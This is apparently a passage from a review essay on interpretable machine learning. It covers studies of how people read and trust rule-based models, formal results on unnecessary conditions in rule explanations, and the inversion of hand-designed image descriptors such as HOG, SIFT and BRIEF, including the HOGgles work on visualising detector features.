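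Being able to simulate the two-feature model did not make people follow it more closely. On ordinary apartments, their estimates differed from the model's predictions about as much as the estimates of people given the eight-feature model with hidden weights differed from that model's predictions. On average, they would have been more accurate if they had copied the model. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model reported slightly more confidence in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't act on that confidence. This difference in confidence did not reappear in a second experiment, in which 750 new participants saw prices closer to the US average.

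The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so the predicted price was far too high. People who could see this weight stayed closer to the mistaken prediction than people who couldn't, even though seeing it could have helped them notice and correct the error. The second experiment gave the same result. On another unusual apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model gave better estimates than people who had one.

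Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the odd number of bathrooms. The later experiments support this explanation. When 1,000 new participants estimated every price before learning about the model, those who saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than participants who saw them in the earlier experiments. In the final experiment, when a note pointed out the unusual apartments to some participants, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

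Differences between the tasks help reconcile the pneumonia case with the results from the apartment shoppers. In the pneumonia case, researchers who knew the subject examined the model itself and found a relationship that made no medical sense as a guide to treatment. The apartment shoppers had to notice one strange input while trying to follow a calculation. A readable rule list could help a doctor reject a bad rule before a hospital adopts the model, yet still not help her spot the patient for whom a sensible rule gives the wrong answer.

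### Longer rules can be more convincing

A reader may also understand a rule perfectly but find it unconvincing. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) defines one model as more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes applying it to new cases, and as more plausible if users are more likely to accept it. A model that gives every case the most common label is as comprehensible as a model can be, but hardly anyone would accept it as an explanation.

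They illustrate the difference with rules that predict the quality of life in cities. One rule predicts a high quality of life if the city has hosted the Summer Olympics. Another predicts it if at least one record was made there and the city has at least 22 companies or organisations. Anyone with the facts could apply either rule, and neither contradicts common knowledge, but people in an earlier study found the Olympic rule much more plausible.

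To find out whether people prefer short rules, Fürnkranz and colleagues made 158 pairs, each with a shorter and a longer rule. The rules predicted traffic deaths in countries, quality of life in cities, film ratings or whether a mushroom is poisonous. The two rules in a pair covered the same or a similar number of cases, and most pairs outside the film data also had similar accuracy, so the longer rule generally predicted no better. Participants on a crowdsourcing site said which rule was more plausible and how strongly they preferred it. The researchers told them they didn't have to check whether the rules were true, and had picked subjects that people could understand but not easily judge.

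Across all the experiments, 390 people gave nearly 3,000 judgments. They did not generally prefer shorter rules, and in two of the four subject areas they weakly preferred longer ones. Fürnkranz and colleagues relate this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description to be more probable than a more general one that includes it. An extra condition can make a rule sound more like an explanation even when it adds nothing to the prediction.

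These results don't conflict with those of Lage and colleagues, because nobody in the plausibility study had to apply a rule to a case. People can take more time to use longer rules and also accept them more readily. A learning algorithm that selected plausible rules might therefore produce models that people accept more readily but apply less well. A designer might also gain acceptance without lengthening the rules, by requiring each condition to point in the expected direction. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Pazzani and colleagues in which experts preferred such rules.

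### Conditions that the prediction doesn't need

A person who gets an unwelcome label will want to know why. In a rule model, the obvious answer is the rule that applied, but that rule may include facts that made no difference. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev base a formal objection to rule models on this. Let κ be the model, v a patient and c her label. A set S of her attributes is sufficient if

$$\forall x:\;\Big(\bigwedge_{i\in S}x_i=v_i\Big)\rightarrow\kappa(x)=c$$

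which means that every possible patient who matches her on the attributes in S gets the same label. S is a minimal reason if it is sufficient and stops being so when we remove any attribute. They call a model comprehensible only if a person can find such a reason by reading it.

One of their examples becomes this list when we replace its symbols with medical facts:

```
if non-smoker and no cough                     then no scan
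else if smoker and cough and under 50          then scan
else if smoker and cough and at least 50
        and weight loss and fever              then scan
else if smoker and cough and no weight loss    then scan
else if smoker and cough and no fever          then scan
else                                           no scan
```

The third rule, which has five conditions, applies to a 62-year-old smoker with a cough, weight loss and a fever. Three of those conditions are unnecessary, because anyone who smokes and has a cough gets a scan. If she were under 50, the second rule would give her one. If she were at least 50, she would get one from the third rule with both weight loss and a fever, from the fourth without weight loss, and from the fifth with weight loss but no fever. Neither smoking nor a cough is enough alone, because a smoker without a cough and a non-smoker with one both get the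 default, "no scan".

To check this by brute force, a reader would have to consider all eight combinations of age group, weight loss and fever. With 20 other attributes instead of three, there would be more than a million. Finding a minimal reason is computationally hard for decision lists and decision sets, so no known method is fast in every case.

Trees are easier for a computer. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) gives a procedure that removes one condition at a time and checks whether the rest still rule out every path with the opposite label. It finds the unneeded illness condition in the clinic's scanning tree, where two paths lead to "no scan": "non-smoker", and "smoker, no respiratory illness, under 50". Without the illness condition, the 62-year-old's smoking still rules out the first path and her age rules out the second.

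Izza and colleagues applied this test to trees learned from public datasets. In the average tree, 32% of the paths contained at least one unnecessary condition with one learning tool and 47% with another. Within those paths, the average share of unnecessary conditions ranged from 16% to 65%, depending on the dataset and tool.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev later measured the share of conditions in each explanation that were unnecessary. On the worst dataset for each learner, this share averaged about 50% for CN2 decision lists, about 60% for one tree learner, and more for another. Many datasets had at least some cases with no unnecessary conditions. In a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease, they found a path with 19 conditions, at least ten of them unnecessary.

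The redundancy figure for lists may be higher than a careful reader would find. In Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's procedure for readers, the reader rules out only the earlier rules that have a different label. But according to their description of the experiment, the explanations they measured included a fact from every earlier rule, even those with the same label. These extra facts can only add to the redundancy.

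Finding out how to change a prediction can be even harder. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that deciding whether any change to the attributes would alter a decision list's label is NP-complete. The change must make a rule with another label apply while keeping every earlier rule from applying, and with enough rules these conditions can be hard to satisfy together. Lage and colleagues asked much easier counterfactual questions, which specified the change, but participants still found them the hardest questions in the study.

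Marques-Silva and Ignatiev conclude that people should get their explanations from software even when the model is a tree or a list. Their programs took a small fraction of a second per case. They also claim that ordinary readers couldn't find minimal reasons by hand, but they base this on these examples and proofs and didn't test any readers. Proofs that the problem is hard in general also don't show that it is hard for a list of three rules, where a reader can check everything. An explanation with an unnecessary condition is still true, and the patient can still use the list to work out her label. But in the example above, the unnecessary condition might lead her to think that the scan depended on her fever.

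### Which claims hold, and at what size

The experiments best support the claim that people can apply a small rule model by hand. Participants who passed the practice questions applied sets of up to ten lines, and each additional line took them about a second. A three-rule CORELS list is well within this range, and the twelve-rule decision set from 2016 is just outside it. CBA's classifiers, which average 69 rules, are far beyond it. If each line still took a second, such a classifier would take about a minute longer to apply than a ten-line set, but Lage and colleagues tested nothing that long. The results of Slack and colleagues suggest that people would also make more mistakes.

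The supporting evidence for describing a whole class is narrower, because it comes from the single pair of models in the 2016 study. To explain a single prediction, it is safer to have a program find the conditions that matter. A short decision set without conflicts comes closest to showing those conditions directly, but its rules can also contain unnecessary ones.

Nobody in these experiments used a rule model to catch a wrong prediction about a real patient or defendant. The best evidence on catching mistakes comes from tests with laypeople on apartment prices, and it gives no reason to expect readability alone to help. The experiments date from 2021 or earlier, and most participants were paid online workers rather than doctors or judges. If the apartment results carry over to hospitals, doctors should make their own estimates before seeing the model's, and the software should warn them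 when a patient is unusual.

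## Recovering images from hand-designed descriptors, 2001 to 2012

Pixel values are meaningless in a rule, and they also change when the correct label doesn't. Almost all of them change if a pedestrian steps to the left or a cloud covers the sun. Vision researchers therefore designed descriptors to change as little as possible in such cases, which meant deliberately discarding information.

*Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (Dalal and Triggs, 2005) introduced the HOG descriptor to find people in photographs. With a linear classifier, it clearly beat earlier descriptors. It also separated people from backgrounds almost perfectly on an existing set of pedestrian photographs, so Dalal and Triggs created a harder set with over 1,800 labelled images of people.

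### From pixels to 3,780 numbers

The standard window for a standing person is 64 pixels wide and 128 pixels high. HOG turns it into a vector as follows:

1. At each pixel, subtract the brightness of the left neighbour from that of the right neighbour, and the brightness of the pixel above from that of the pixel below. These two differences are the gradient. In a colour photograph, do this separately for red, green and blue, and keep the strongest of the three gradients.
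2. Work out the gradient's strength and direction. Opposite directions count as the same, so angles run from 0 to 180 degrees.
3. Divide the window into cells of 8 by 8 pixels. Each cell has nine bins, centred at 10, 30, 50 degrees and so on up to 170. Every pixel in the cell votes with its strength, and splits its vote between the two nearest bins.
4. Group the cells into overlapping blocks of 2 by 2. Divide the 36 numbers in each block by their overall length as a vector.
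5. Join the numbers from all the blocks into one long vector.

(Dalal's own outline, which Ramalingam, in *Human detection using histogram of oriented gradients*, reproduces, begins with gamma compression, a step that brings bright and dark values closer together. The examples here leave it out.)

Take a pixel whose right neighbour is 3 levels brighter than its left one, and whose lower neighbour is 4 levels brighter than its upper one. Its gradient is (3, 4), so its strength is √(3² + 4²) = 5 and its angle is about 53.13 degrees. That is 3.13 degrees past the centre of the 50-degree bin and 16.87 short of the centre of the 70-degree bin. The nearer bin gets the larger share:

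$$5\times\frac{16.87}{20}\approx 4.22 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 5\times\frac{3.13}{20}\approx 0.78$$

Without the split, a change in angle from 59.9 to 60.1 degrees would move a pixel's whole vote from one bin to the next.

Step 4, block normalisation, removes the effect of contrast. In its simplest form it replaces the block's vector v with

$$\frac{v}{\sqrt{\lVert v\rVert^2+\epsilon^2}}$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If our pixel were the only one in its block with a gradient, the length of v would be 4.29 and the two votes would become 0.98 and 0.18. Doubling the contrast doubles both votes and also the length, so the results stay the same.

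The window has 8 cells across and 16 down. A block two cells wide and two cells high fits in 7 × 15 = 105 positions, and 105 × 36 = 3,780. Most cells belong to four blocks, so their histograms appear four times in the vector, each time divided by a different length. Before normalisation there are only 128 × 9 = 1,152 histogram values for 8,192 pixels, or about one for every seven pixels. (The version with 31 numbers per cell, mentioned earlier, is a later one that avoids most of this repetition.)

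### Images that HOG can't tell apart

Each kind of information that HOG discards disappears at a particular step, and each loss makes different images look alike to a detector:

| What HOG discards | Where it goes | Two images with the same vector, or nearly the same |
|---|---|---|
| Overall brightness | HOG uses only differences between pixels | A photograph and a copy with every pixel 20 levels brighter |
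| Colour | Only the strongest of three gradients counts | A photograph and a copy with its red and blue values swapped |
| Which side of an edge is lighter | Opposite directions count as the same | A photograph and its negative |
| Strength of contrast | Block normalisation | A photograph and a copy with half the contrast |
| Exact position of an edge | Cells add up votes from 64 pixels | An edge two pixels from the side of a cell and one four pixels from it |

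The 31-number version does record which side of an edge is lighter. The last row is approximate because in the original version a pixel also shares its vote with neighbouring cells, which leaves a weak trace of where the edge was.

Dalal and Triggs varied each stage of the computation and found that fine-scale gradients, fine orientation bins, careful normalisation and coarse spatial bins, which discard exact position, were all important for good results. A detector of people therefore works better if it records the directions of edges precisely and their positions only roughly, presumably because arms and legs move. But edges may not be essential to the explanation. *Why do linear SVMs trained on HOG features perform so well?* (2014) attributes HOG's success to the way it preserves relations between nearby pixels, and reports that a classifier built on those relations alone performs well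 without any assumptions about edges.

If two images have the same HOG vector, every classifier that uses only HOG must give them the same score. Tatu, Lauze and colleagues (2011) built such pairs in *Exploring the representation capabilities of the HOG descriptor*. They took two different images and altered one until its HOG vector matched the other's, while keeping its original appearance to a human viewer.

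This worked when the HOG patches barely overlapped, and less well as the overlap grew. That makes sense, because a pixel in several patches has to fit several histograms at once. Detectors normally use overlapping blocks, so the experiment doesn't show that any photograph can pass for any other. Because the matching images were built deliberately, it also doesn't show how often ordinary photographs from different categories share a vector, which is one of the questions Tatu and colleagues raise. They describe their work as a step towards a sampling theorem for HOG, a rule for how densely one must compute the descriptor to determine the image.

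### Gist, 2001

Other researchers tried to recover an unknown image from its descriptor alone, and an early case involved descriptors of whole scenes. In *Modeling the Shape of the Scene*, Oliva and Torralba (2001) wanted a computer to recognise a street or a coast without first finding any cars or waves. They described scenes by properties such as openness and naturalness, which they estimated from the directions and sizes of the patterns in different parts of the image. This work led to a descriptor called gist, which Oliva and Torralba (2006) explain in *Building the Gist of a Scene*. Computing it involves applying filters that each measure how strongly the image varies in one direction and at one scale, then pooling the results over large regions and compressing them into a short vector.

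Vondrick and colleagues credit Oliva and Torralba with a simple iterative procedure for turning a gist descriptor back into an image. Such a procedure can start from random noise, then repeatedly compute the image's gist and adjust the pixels to bring it closer to the target gist. Because gist pools over large regions, the resulting image can show the rough layout of contours and textures but not the objects.

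The 2006 paper shows how much a viewer can read into a rough layout. Viewers of a blurred picture confidently described a street with cars and buildings, but the sharp version shows that the buildings were pieces of furniture. A reconstruction from gist leaves at least as much room for this kind of mistake. It can show what layout information the descriptor holds, but it is unreliable as a picture of what was there.

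### SIFT, 2011

SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, describes small regions instead of whole scenes. A detector picks out regions with distinctive patterns, often thousands in one photograph. SIFT then summarises each region with 128 numbers that form histograms of gradient directions, much like HOG's. Search services used these vectors to find copies of a picture among millions. A copyright holder looking for pirated copies could send such a service the descriptors and keep the pictures private.

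Weinzaepfel, Jégou and Pérez (2011), in *Reconstructing an image from its local descriptors*, tested whether this really kept the pictures private. Earlier reconstructions, they note, had served to display what a set of features conveys, and they cite one from filter outputs as early as 1992. They took the position of an attacker who has the descriptors, the position and shape of each region, and a collection of unrelated photographs:

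1. For each region, find the region in the collection with the most similar SIFT vector.
2. Copy that piece of photograph and stretch or rotate it to fit the original region.
3. Paste the pieces onto a canvas from largest to smallest, so that small, detailed pieces end up on top. Shift the colours and brightness of each new piece so that it matches what is already there along the border.
4. Fill any remaining gaps by blending smoothly from their edges.

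The collection held 1,491 holiday photographs with about 6.8 million SIFT descriptors. The reconstructions were often recognisable even when the collection contained nothing from the same scene. Famous monuments were easy to identify, and buildings and text came out better than plants or people. In one street scene a viewer could locate the cars but not tell their brands, and a face was recognisable if it was large enough. A picture with only 63 regions came out badly because blending had to fill in most of it.

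Weinzaepfel and colleagues judged these results by eye and didn't ask volunteers to identify anything, but a few clear successes are enough to justify a privacy warning. They advised content owners to take care, though they doubted the reconstructions were good enough to sell as pirated copies. The attack also depends on knowing where each region was in the image. Search services often used this information to check their matches, so it was likely to accompany the descriptors.

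The pictures are harder to interpret as evidence about SIFT itself, because everything visible in them, apart from the blended areas, comes from other photographs. A black-and-white picture was reconstructed in colour, and the dominant colour changed with the collection, because the first pieces pasted set the colour for the rest. The reconstructions show that a SIFT vector is specific enough to find a suitable piece, but not which details of that piece the vector contained.

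### Binary descriptors, 2012

In *Beyond bits*, D'Angelo, Alahi and Vandergheynst (2012) recovered images without using a collection of photographs. They worked from BRIEF and FREAK, two descriptors designed for phones. Each descriptor takes a small patch, typically 32 by 32 pixels, and compares the average brightness at many pairs of spots. Each comparison produces one bit, which records which spot is brighter. With 512 pairs, the descriptor reduces an 8,192-bit patch to 512 bits.

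Before the descriptor reduces them to bits, the comparisons are ordinary subtractions, so a table of known weights L turns the patch p into its 512 differences. D'Angelo and colleagues first solved this easier case, in which the exact differences d are available:

$$\hat{p}=\underset{p}{\operatorname{argmin}}\;\lambda\lVert Lp-d\rVert_1+\lVert p\rVert_{TV}$$

The first term is again the mismatch, and the second is an image prior. Because there are 1,024 unknown pixels and only 512 differences, much of the result depends on the prior. The prior is total variation, the sum of the changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels, so it favours smooth areas with few edges. The method also sets the average brightness, which the differences don't determine, as with the four-pixel strip.

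D'Angelo, Jacques and colleagues (2012), in *From Bits to Images*, then recovered patches from the bits alone. To their surprise, a version of the first algorithm often worked on bits without any changes, but for some patches it returned nothing. They replaced it with this one:

1. Start with a blank patch.
2. Compute its bits and compare them with the given bits.
3. For each wrong bit, lighten one of the two spots a little and darken the other.
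4. Simplify the patch by describing it as a sum of light-and-dark patterns of different sizes, keeping the strongest 40% and dropping the rest.
5. Reset the average brightness to a middle grey and return to step 2, for 200 rounds.

A single recovered patch often looks nothing like the original, but its main edge runs in the right direction. Averaging many overlapping patches joins the correct pieces of edge into recognisable outlines. When a photograph of book covers was reconstructed from its FREAK bits, three of the four titles were readable. Someone who intercepted the data between a phone and an image search service could therefore find out what the owner was looking at.

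The reconstructions also showed a difference between the two descriptors that matching tests had not explained. BRIEF spreads its comparisons over the whole patch, and its inversions show broad, blurred edges. FREAK makes its finest comparisons near the centre, and its inversions show a small, sharp edge there with little detail around it. On the book covers, BRIEF reconstructed large shapes such as a butterfly better, while FREAK reconstructed text better. A designer could use this difference to choose between the descriptors or to combine them.

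These reconstructions are better evidence of what a descriptor contains than the SIFT pictures are, because the only outside assumptions are a fixed average brightness and a preference for simple patches. If a title is readable in the reconstruction, it must have come from the descriptor's bits. But the method requires knowing exactly which spots the descriptor compares, and it relies on each comparison being a simple subtraction. D'Angelo and colleagues thought it very unlikely to work for SIFT, whose histograms, like HOG's, lose the exact positions of gradients.

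### The HOG glyph

Researchers who wanted to look at a HOG vector usually drew a glyph, a black-and-white diagram that Dalal and Triggs had popularised. Each cell contains a small star of strokes, one for each direction bin, and strokes are brighter for bins with larger numbers. Strokes run along the edge, at right angles to the gradient, so our example pixel would contribute a bright stroke at 140 degrees and a faint one at 160. In a good glyph of a pedestrian, the brightest strokes trace the head, shoulders and legs.

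The glyph was easy to produce. VLFeat's *HOG features*, a tutorial for a computer vision library, uses the same function to compute the descriptor and draw it. Drawing a glyph requires no photo collection or search, and it adds no colours or textures from elsewhere. Researchers could also draw a detector's positive weights this way to see which edges raised its score for a person.

The glyph has no image prior, so viewers must supply their own by guessing which strokes in hundreds of little stars belong to the same outline and what kind of object would produce them. An experienced researcher who already knows that the window contains a pedestrian will easily find the legs, so that researcher's reading is a poor test of whether the drawing shows them. Vondrick and colleagues seem to have been the first to measure how well people read glyphs, as part of their work on inverting HOG.

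## HOGgles, 2012 to 2015

The detector that found a car in a patch of water was a deformable part model trained to detect cars on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs with labelled objects in 20 classes. *Recent Advances in Object Detection* (2018) says this design used to win all the object detection competitions. A deformable part model scores windows of a photograph at every position and at many scales, using a coarse HOG template for the whole object and about eight finer templates for its parts, which can shift slightly.

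Researchers disagreed about whether to blame such mistakes on the features, the learning algorithm or the training data. When Vondrick and colleagues inverted the HOG vector of the water, the result looked like a car, and they took this as evidence against HOG. They published the argument as a preprint in 2012, a conference paper in 2013 and a longer version in 2015. The conference paper, *HOGgles* (Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues, 2013), gave the method its name by comparing it to "HOG goggles" that let a person see the world as a HOG detector does.

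### Why gradient descent failed

Gradient descent is the obvious way to minimise ‖φ(x) − y‖², the squared distance between an image's HOG vector and the given vector y. It calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect the distance, adjusts all the pixels a little to reduce it, and repeats.

Vondrick and colleagues tried this and got poor pictures. They numerically estimated the effect of changing each pixel, which for an 80 by 80 grey patch means 6,400 estimates at every step. They suggest that HOG is too sensitive to noise and that the search often stops at a local minimum, an image that any small change would make worse even though a very different image would fit better.

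Mahendran and Vedaldi made gradient descent work well with two changes. They rebuilt HOG as a neural network, so they could calculate the effects of pixel changes exactly, and they added an image prior that penalises abrupt changes in brightness. Their method took about a minute per picture, compared with two or three seconds for HOGgles on the same processor.

### Three simpler methods

Without a working gradient method, Vondrick and colleagues developed four other algorithms. They regarded three as baselines for judging the fourth.

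Exemplar LDA (linear discriminant analysis) treats the vector y as the only known example of some object and searches for more. It builds a detector with the weights

$$w=\Sigma^{-1}(y-\mu)$$

where μ is the average HOG vector of a large collection of windows, and Σ records how much each number in the vector varies and which numbers vary together. Suppose y is 2 above average on each of two unrelated numbers, whose variances are 4 and 1. The weights are then 2/4 = 0.5 and 2/1 = 2. The second number counts for more because it rarely strays so far from its average. The method scores every window in a database of photographs and averages the pixels of the K best matches, z₁ to z_K:

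$$\phi_A^{-1}(y)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}z_i$$

The matches don't have to show the right object. In the tests, Vondrick and colleagues excluded the object's own class from the database, so every match showed something else. Each match still shared some edges with the original, and the average of the matches looked surprisingly like it. The method is slow because every inversion requires running a detector over the whole database.

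Ridge regression takes less than a second. It assumes that images and their HOG vectors together follow a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve, and calculates the most probable image for y:

$$\phi_B^{-1}(y)=\Sigma_{XY}\Sigma_{YY}^{-1}(y-\mu_Y)+\mu_X$$

The formula starts from the average image, μ_X, and adjusts it according to how y differs from the average HOG vector, μ_Y. The two matrices record how pixels vary with HOG numbers and how HOG numbers vary with one another.

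The results are blurred because HOG barely records where in a cell an edge lies. Suppose the vector fits three strips of pixels equally well: (0, 90, 90, 90), (0, 0, 90, 90) and (0, 0, 0, 90). Each strip has one sharp edge, but ridge regression returns their average, (0, 30, 60, 90), which is a gradual ramp.

Direct optimisation goes back to the original objective but considers only images made from patterns that are common in photographs:

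$$\phi_C^{-1}(y)=U\rho^*,\qquad \rho^*=\underset{\rho}{\operatorname{argmin}}\;\lVert\phi(U\rho)-y\rVert_2^2$$

The columns of U are small striped patterns of various sizes and positions, and ρ gives the weight of each. The algorithm adjusts one weight at a time and restarts from several random points to avoid local minima. It recovers finer detail than the two averaging methods but adds noise.

### Paired dictionaries

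The main algorithm uses two dictionaries. A dictionary is a collection of patterns, called elements, that can be added together in different amounts to approximate many patches. One dictionary, U, holds pieces of images, and the other, V, holds the corresponding pieces of HOG vectors. If the same weights α work for both, then

$$x=U\alpha\qquad\text{and}\qquad y=V\alpha$$

To invert y, the algorithm finds weights that rebuild it from V and applies them to U:

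$$\phi_D^{-1}(y)=U\alpha^*,\qquad \alpha^*=\underset{\alpha}{\operatorname{argmin}}\;\lVert V\alpha-y\rVert_2^2\;\;\text{subject to}\;\;\lVert\alpha\rVert_1\le\lambda$$

Here ‖α‖₁ is the sum of the weights, ignoring minus signs, and λ is a limit on that sum.

For a small example, take images of four pixels, written as differences from middle grey, and a descriptor with two numbers, one for vertical edges and one for horizontal edges. Each dictionary has two elements:

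| Element | Image, top row | Image, bottom row | Descriptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, vertical edge | −10, +10 | −10, +10 | (1, 0) |
| 2, horizontal edge | +10, +10 | −10, −10 | (0, 1) |

Suppose the vector to invert is (3, 1). With a limit of 4, weights of 3 and 1 rebuild it exactly. Three times the first image plus the second gives a top row of −20, +40 and a bottom row of −40, +20. With a limit of 2, the closest fit has weights of 2 and 0, and both rows become −20, +20. The picture now shows a clean vertical edge but not the fainter horizontal edge, which was present in the vector. A tight limit keeps noise out of the picture but can remove real detail.

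Vondrick and colleagues learned both dictionaries together, from patches xᵢ, by minimising

$$\sum_i\left(\lVert x_i-U\alpha_i\rVert_2^2+\lVert\phi(x_i)-V\alpha_i\rVert_2^2\right)$$

with the same limit on each patch's weights and further limits on the size of the elements. Since one set of weights has to rebuild both the patch and its HOG vector, the elements of the two dictionaries come out in matching pairs. The real dictionaries had about 1,000 pairs, learned from about a million patches in a few hours.

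According to the 2012 preprint, learning became impractical for large patches, so each element covers only 5 by 5 HOG cells, or about 40 by 40 pixels. To invert a patch of 10 by 10 cells, the program inverts 36 pieces separately and averages the results where they overlap. Vondrick and colleagues released the code, which inverts a patch of reasonable size in less than a second.

Inversion is fast partly because the program never computes HOG on the picture it is making. This relies on the assumption that weights that rebuild the vector will also produce a picture with that vector. The assumption holds in the small example but not for HOG, because block normalisation makes HOG non-linear. Doubling the weights doubles both the picture's contrast and Vα, but doubling the contrast of a real photograph hardly changes its HOG vector.

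Mahendran and Vedaldi measured the resulting error on 100 photographs. They computed HOG on each inverted picture and found how far the result was from the target vector. They expressed this distance as a percentage of the average distance between the vectors of two different photographs. The error was 66% for HOGgles and 28% for their own method. Vondrick and colleagues had inverted a vector, computed HOG on the result and inverted that. They had judged by eye that the loss was minor.

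Comparing pixels instead of HOG vectors gives a different ranking. Dosovitskiy and Brox report pixel errors of 0.61 for HOGgles, 0.63 for Mahendran and Vedaldi's method and 0.24 for their own network. HOGgles pictures resemble the original photographs about as closely as Mahendran and Vedaldi's do, but fit the HOG vectors much less well.

### Correct pixels and recognisable objects

Vondrick and colleagues compared their four algorithms in two ways. First, they measured the correlation between the inverted picture's pixels and the original's, where 1 is perfect. Correlation ignores overall brightness and contrast, which HOG doesn't preserve. Second, they had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk choose which of the 20 PASCAL classes an inverted picture showed. The workers had passed a training course and an exam, and three of them judged each of 2,000 windows containing PASCAL objects.

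| Method | Pixel correlation | Objects named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplar LDA | 0.671 | 28.2% |
| Ridge regression | 0.656 | 25.8% |
| Paired dictionaries | 0.637 | 38.3% |
| Direct optimisation | 0.620 | 35.5% |
| HOG glyph | – | 19.1% |
| HOG glyph, read by doctoral students | – | 23.3% |
| Guessing | – | 5% |

Exemplar LDA had the highest correlation in 15 of the 20 classes and paired dictionaries in none, yet people recognised far more objects with paired dictionaries. This is probably because a blurred image can correlate better with the original than a sharp one whose details are slightly out of place. For example, if the original is a strip of five pixels with a bright line in the middle (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), an equally thin line one pixel away (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) has a correlation of −0.25 with it, while a smear (0, 1, 1, 1, 0) has a correlation of 0.41. A smear is therefore the safer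 guess when the line's position can't be recovered from the vector. But a person can recognise a chair whose legs are all a pixel out of place, and may not recognise one whose legs are too blurred to see.

Even doctoral students in computer vision at MIT, who saw glyphs in their work, did badly with them. They named none of the sheep or sofas, though the zeros suggest that they judged only a few windows per class. They saw only glyphs, so the test doesn't show how much better they would have done with inverted pictures. The glyph was the best display for bicycles, with 40.5% correct against 30.7% for paired dictionaries, probably because wheels produce a distinctive ring of strokes.

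Paired dictionaries had a smaller and less consistent lead over direct optimisation, which did better in nine classes, including cats (38% against 20%) and motorbikes (40% against 22%). HOGgles made HOG vectors easier to read than glyphs did, but even with the best method, people got more than 60% of the objects wrong.

The classes that people found hard to recognize in the inverted pictures were largely those on which HOG detectors performed poorly. The rank correlation between the two difficulty rankings was 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Vondrick and colleagues conclude that people can predict a detector's performance by looking at inverted pictures. A simpler explanation for the correlation may be that some classes are hard to recognize in any form. Chairs come in many shapes, and plates and people often obscure tables. Comparing these results with people's mistakes on blurred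 or shrunken photographs might have shown how much of the correlation was due to HOG.

### People as HOG detectors

To test whether a better learning algorithm could get more out of HOG, Vondrick and colleagues asked people to classify image windows in place of the detector. For each of four object classes, they took about 5,000 windows from the detector's top results on PASCAL's 2007 photographs. About 20% contained the right object and the rest were false alarms. Mechanical Turk workers saw only the HOG inversion of each window and said whether it showed, for example, a chair. Each window's score was the share of 25 workers who said yes.

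The measure was average precision, which is high when the true objects come first in the ranking. Roughly, one finds the share of correct windows from the top of the list down to each true object, then averages those shares. If the only two chairs are in places 1 and 4, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, so average precision is 0.75. A random ranking of these windows would score about 0.2.

| Class | People, inverted pictures | Detector, HOG vectors | People, photographs |
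|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.96 |
| Cat | 0.78 | 0.58 | – |
| Car | 0.83 | 0.87 | – |
| Person | 0.69 | 0.79 | – |

Vondrick and colleagues treat people as an ideal learning algorithm. People did about as well as the detector on cars and only somewhat better on chairs, so the researchers conclude that the detector was probably close to the limit of what HOG allows, though they see room for improvement on cats. MIT News' *Teaching computers to see* states more boldly that the learning algorithms were fine, more data wouldn't help, and the problem was the choice of features.

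The workers' scores show what is possible with HOG, because a program could in principle invert the vectors and judge the pictures as they did. The scores don't establish an upper limit, though. The detector beat the workers on two of the four classes, so they were not ideal learners. (For the "person" class, Vondrick and colleagues suggest that humans are good at imagining people in abstract drawings.) The workers also saw HOGgles pictures, which leave out some of the information in the vectors. A better reader of HOG vectors might score higher.

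On this reading, the results for cats and chairs suggest a problem with the detector's learning algorithm or its training data. People ranked the cats much better than the detector did, using only information derived from the same HOG vectors. They had the advantage of having seen cats all their lives, but that is an argument for giving the detector more training data, which wouldn't help if the features were to blame.

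The 0.96 for chairs shows that the windows were clear enough. Vondrick and colleagues use the gap between 0.96 and 0.63 as evidence of how much information HOG discards. But some of the loss must come from the inversion, and the experiment can't separate that from the loss caused by HOG.

The test also left out every object the detector had missed, because all the windows came from the detector's own results. In a footnote to the preprint, Vondrick and colleagues say that a full test would have cost too much and that this one can only rank detectors relative to one another. The detector scored 0.58 for cats here, but a detector of the same type scores only 0.23 on the complete 2007 test.

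### Are the features to blame?

The main evidence against HOG was a gallery of the detector's most confident false alarms for cars, chairs and people. The mistakes look absurd in the photographs, where the chair detector had fired on buses and the person detector on cherries, but in the inverted pictures they look like cars, chairs and people. MIT News describes one that seems to show a woman at a vanity mirror but is really an aeroplane over a forest. The preprint concludes that "the features are to blame". The conference paper repeats the phrase but limits the claim to "these particular failures" and acknowledges that detectors make many other kinds of error.

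The argument works if some real car has nearly the same HOG vector as the water, because then no HOG classifier could reliably tell them apart. The inverted picture is supposed to show what that car would look like. But the original photograph of the water is also an inversion of the vector, and it fits perfectly and contains no car, so the vector alone doesn't determine that the picture should show one. The algorithm produced something car-like from both the vector and the dictionaries, and given the average error of 66%, the picture may not have the required HOG vector either.

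The dictionaries are an image prior learned from photographs, so they can add things that the vector doesn't contain, as Dosovitskiy and Brox's network did with colour. HOGgles also added colour when Vondrick and colleagues trained the image dictionary on colour patches, though indoor scenes and manufactured objects got arbitrary colours. In the small example above, if most horizontal edges in the training photographs lay between sky and grass, the second image element would be blue above green, and every picture that used it would show some blue and green. A dictionary could also add the outline of a wheel if the vector contained only weak evidence of a curve.

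Viewers can also read their own expectations into an inverted image. For *Learning visual biases from human imagination*, Vondrick, Pirsiavash and colleagues (2014) generated 150,000 random feature vectors, none taken from a photograph, inverted them with HOGgles and asked Mechanical Turk workers which ones showed a car. Each picture looks like noise, but the average of the vectors that workers labelled as cars inverts to a recognisable vehicle on a dark road under a lighter sky. When asked about a "sports ball", workers in India chose vectors whose average was red, like a cricket ball, while workers in the United States chose vectors whose average was brown or orange.

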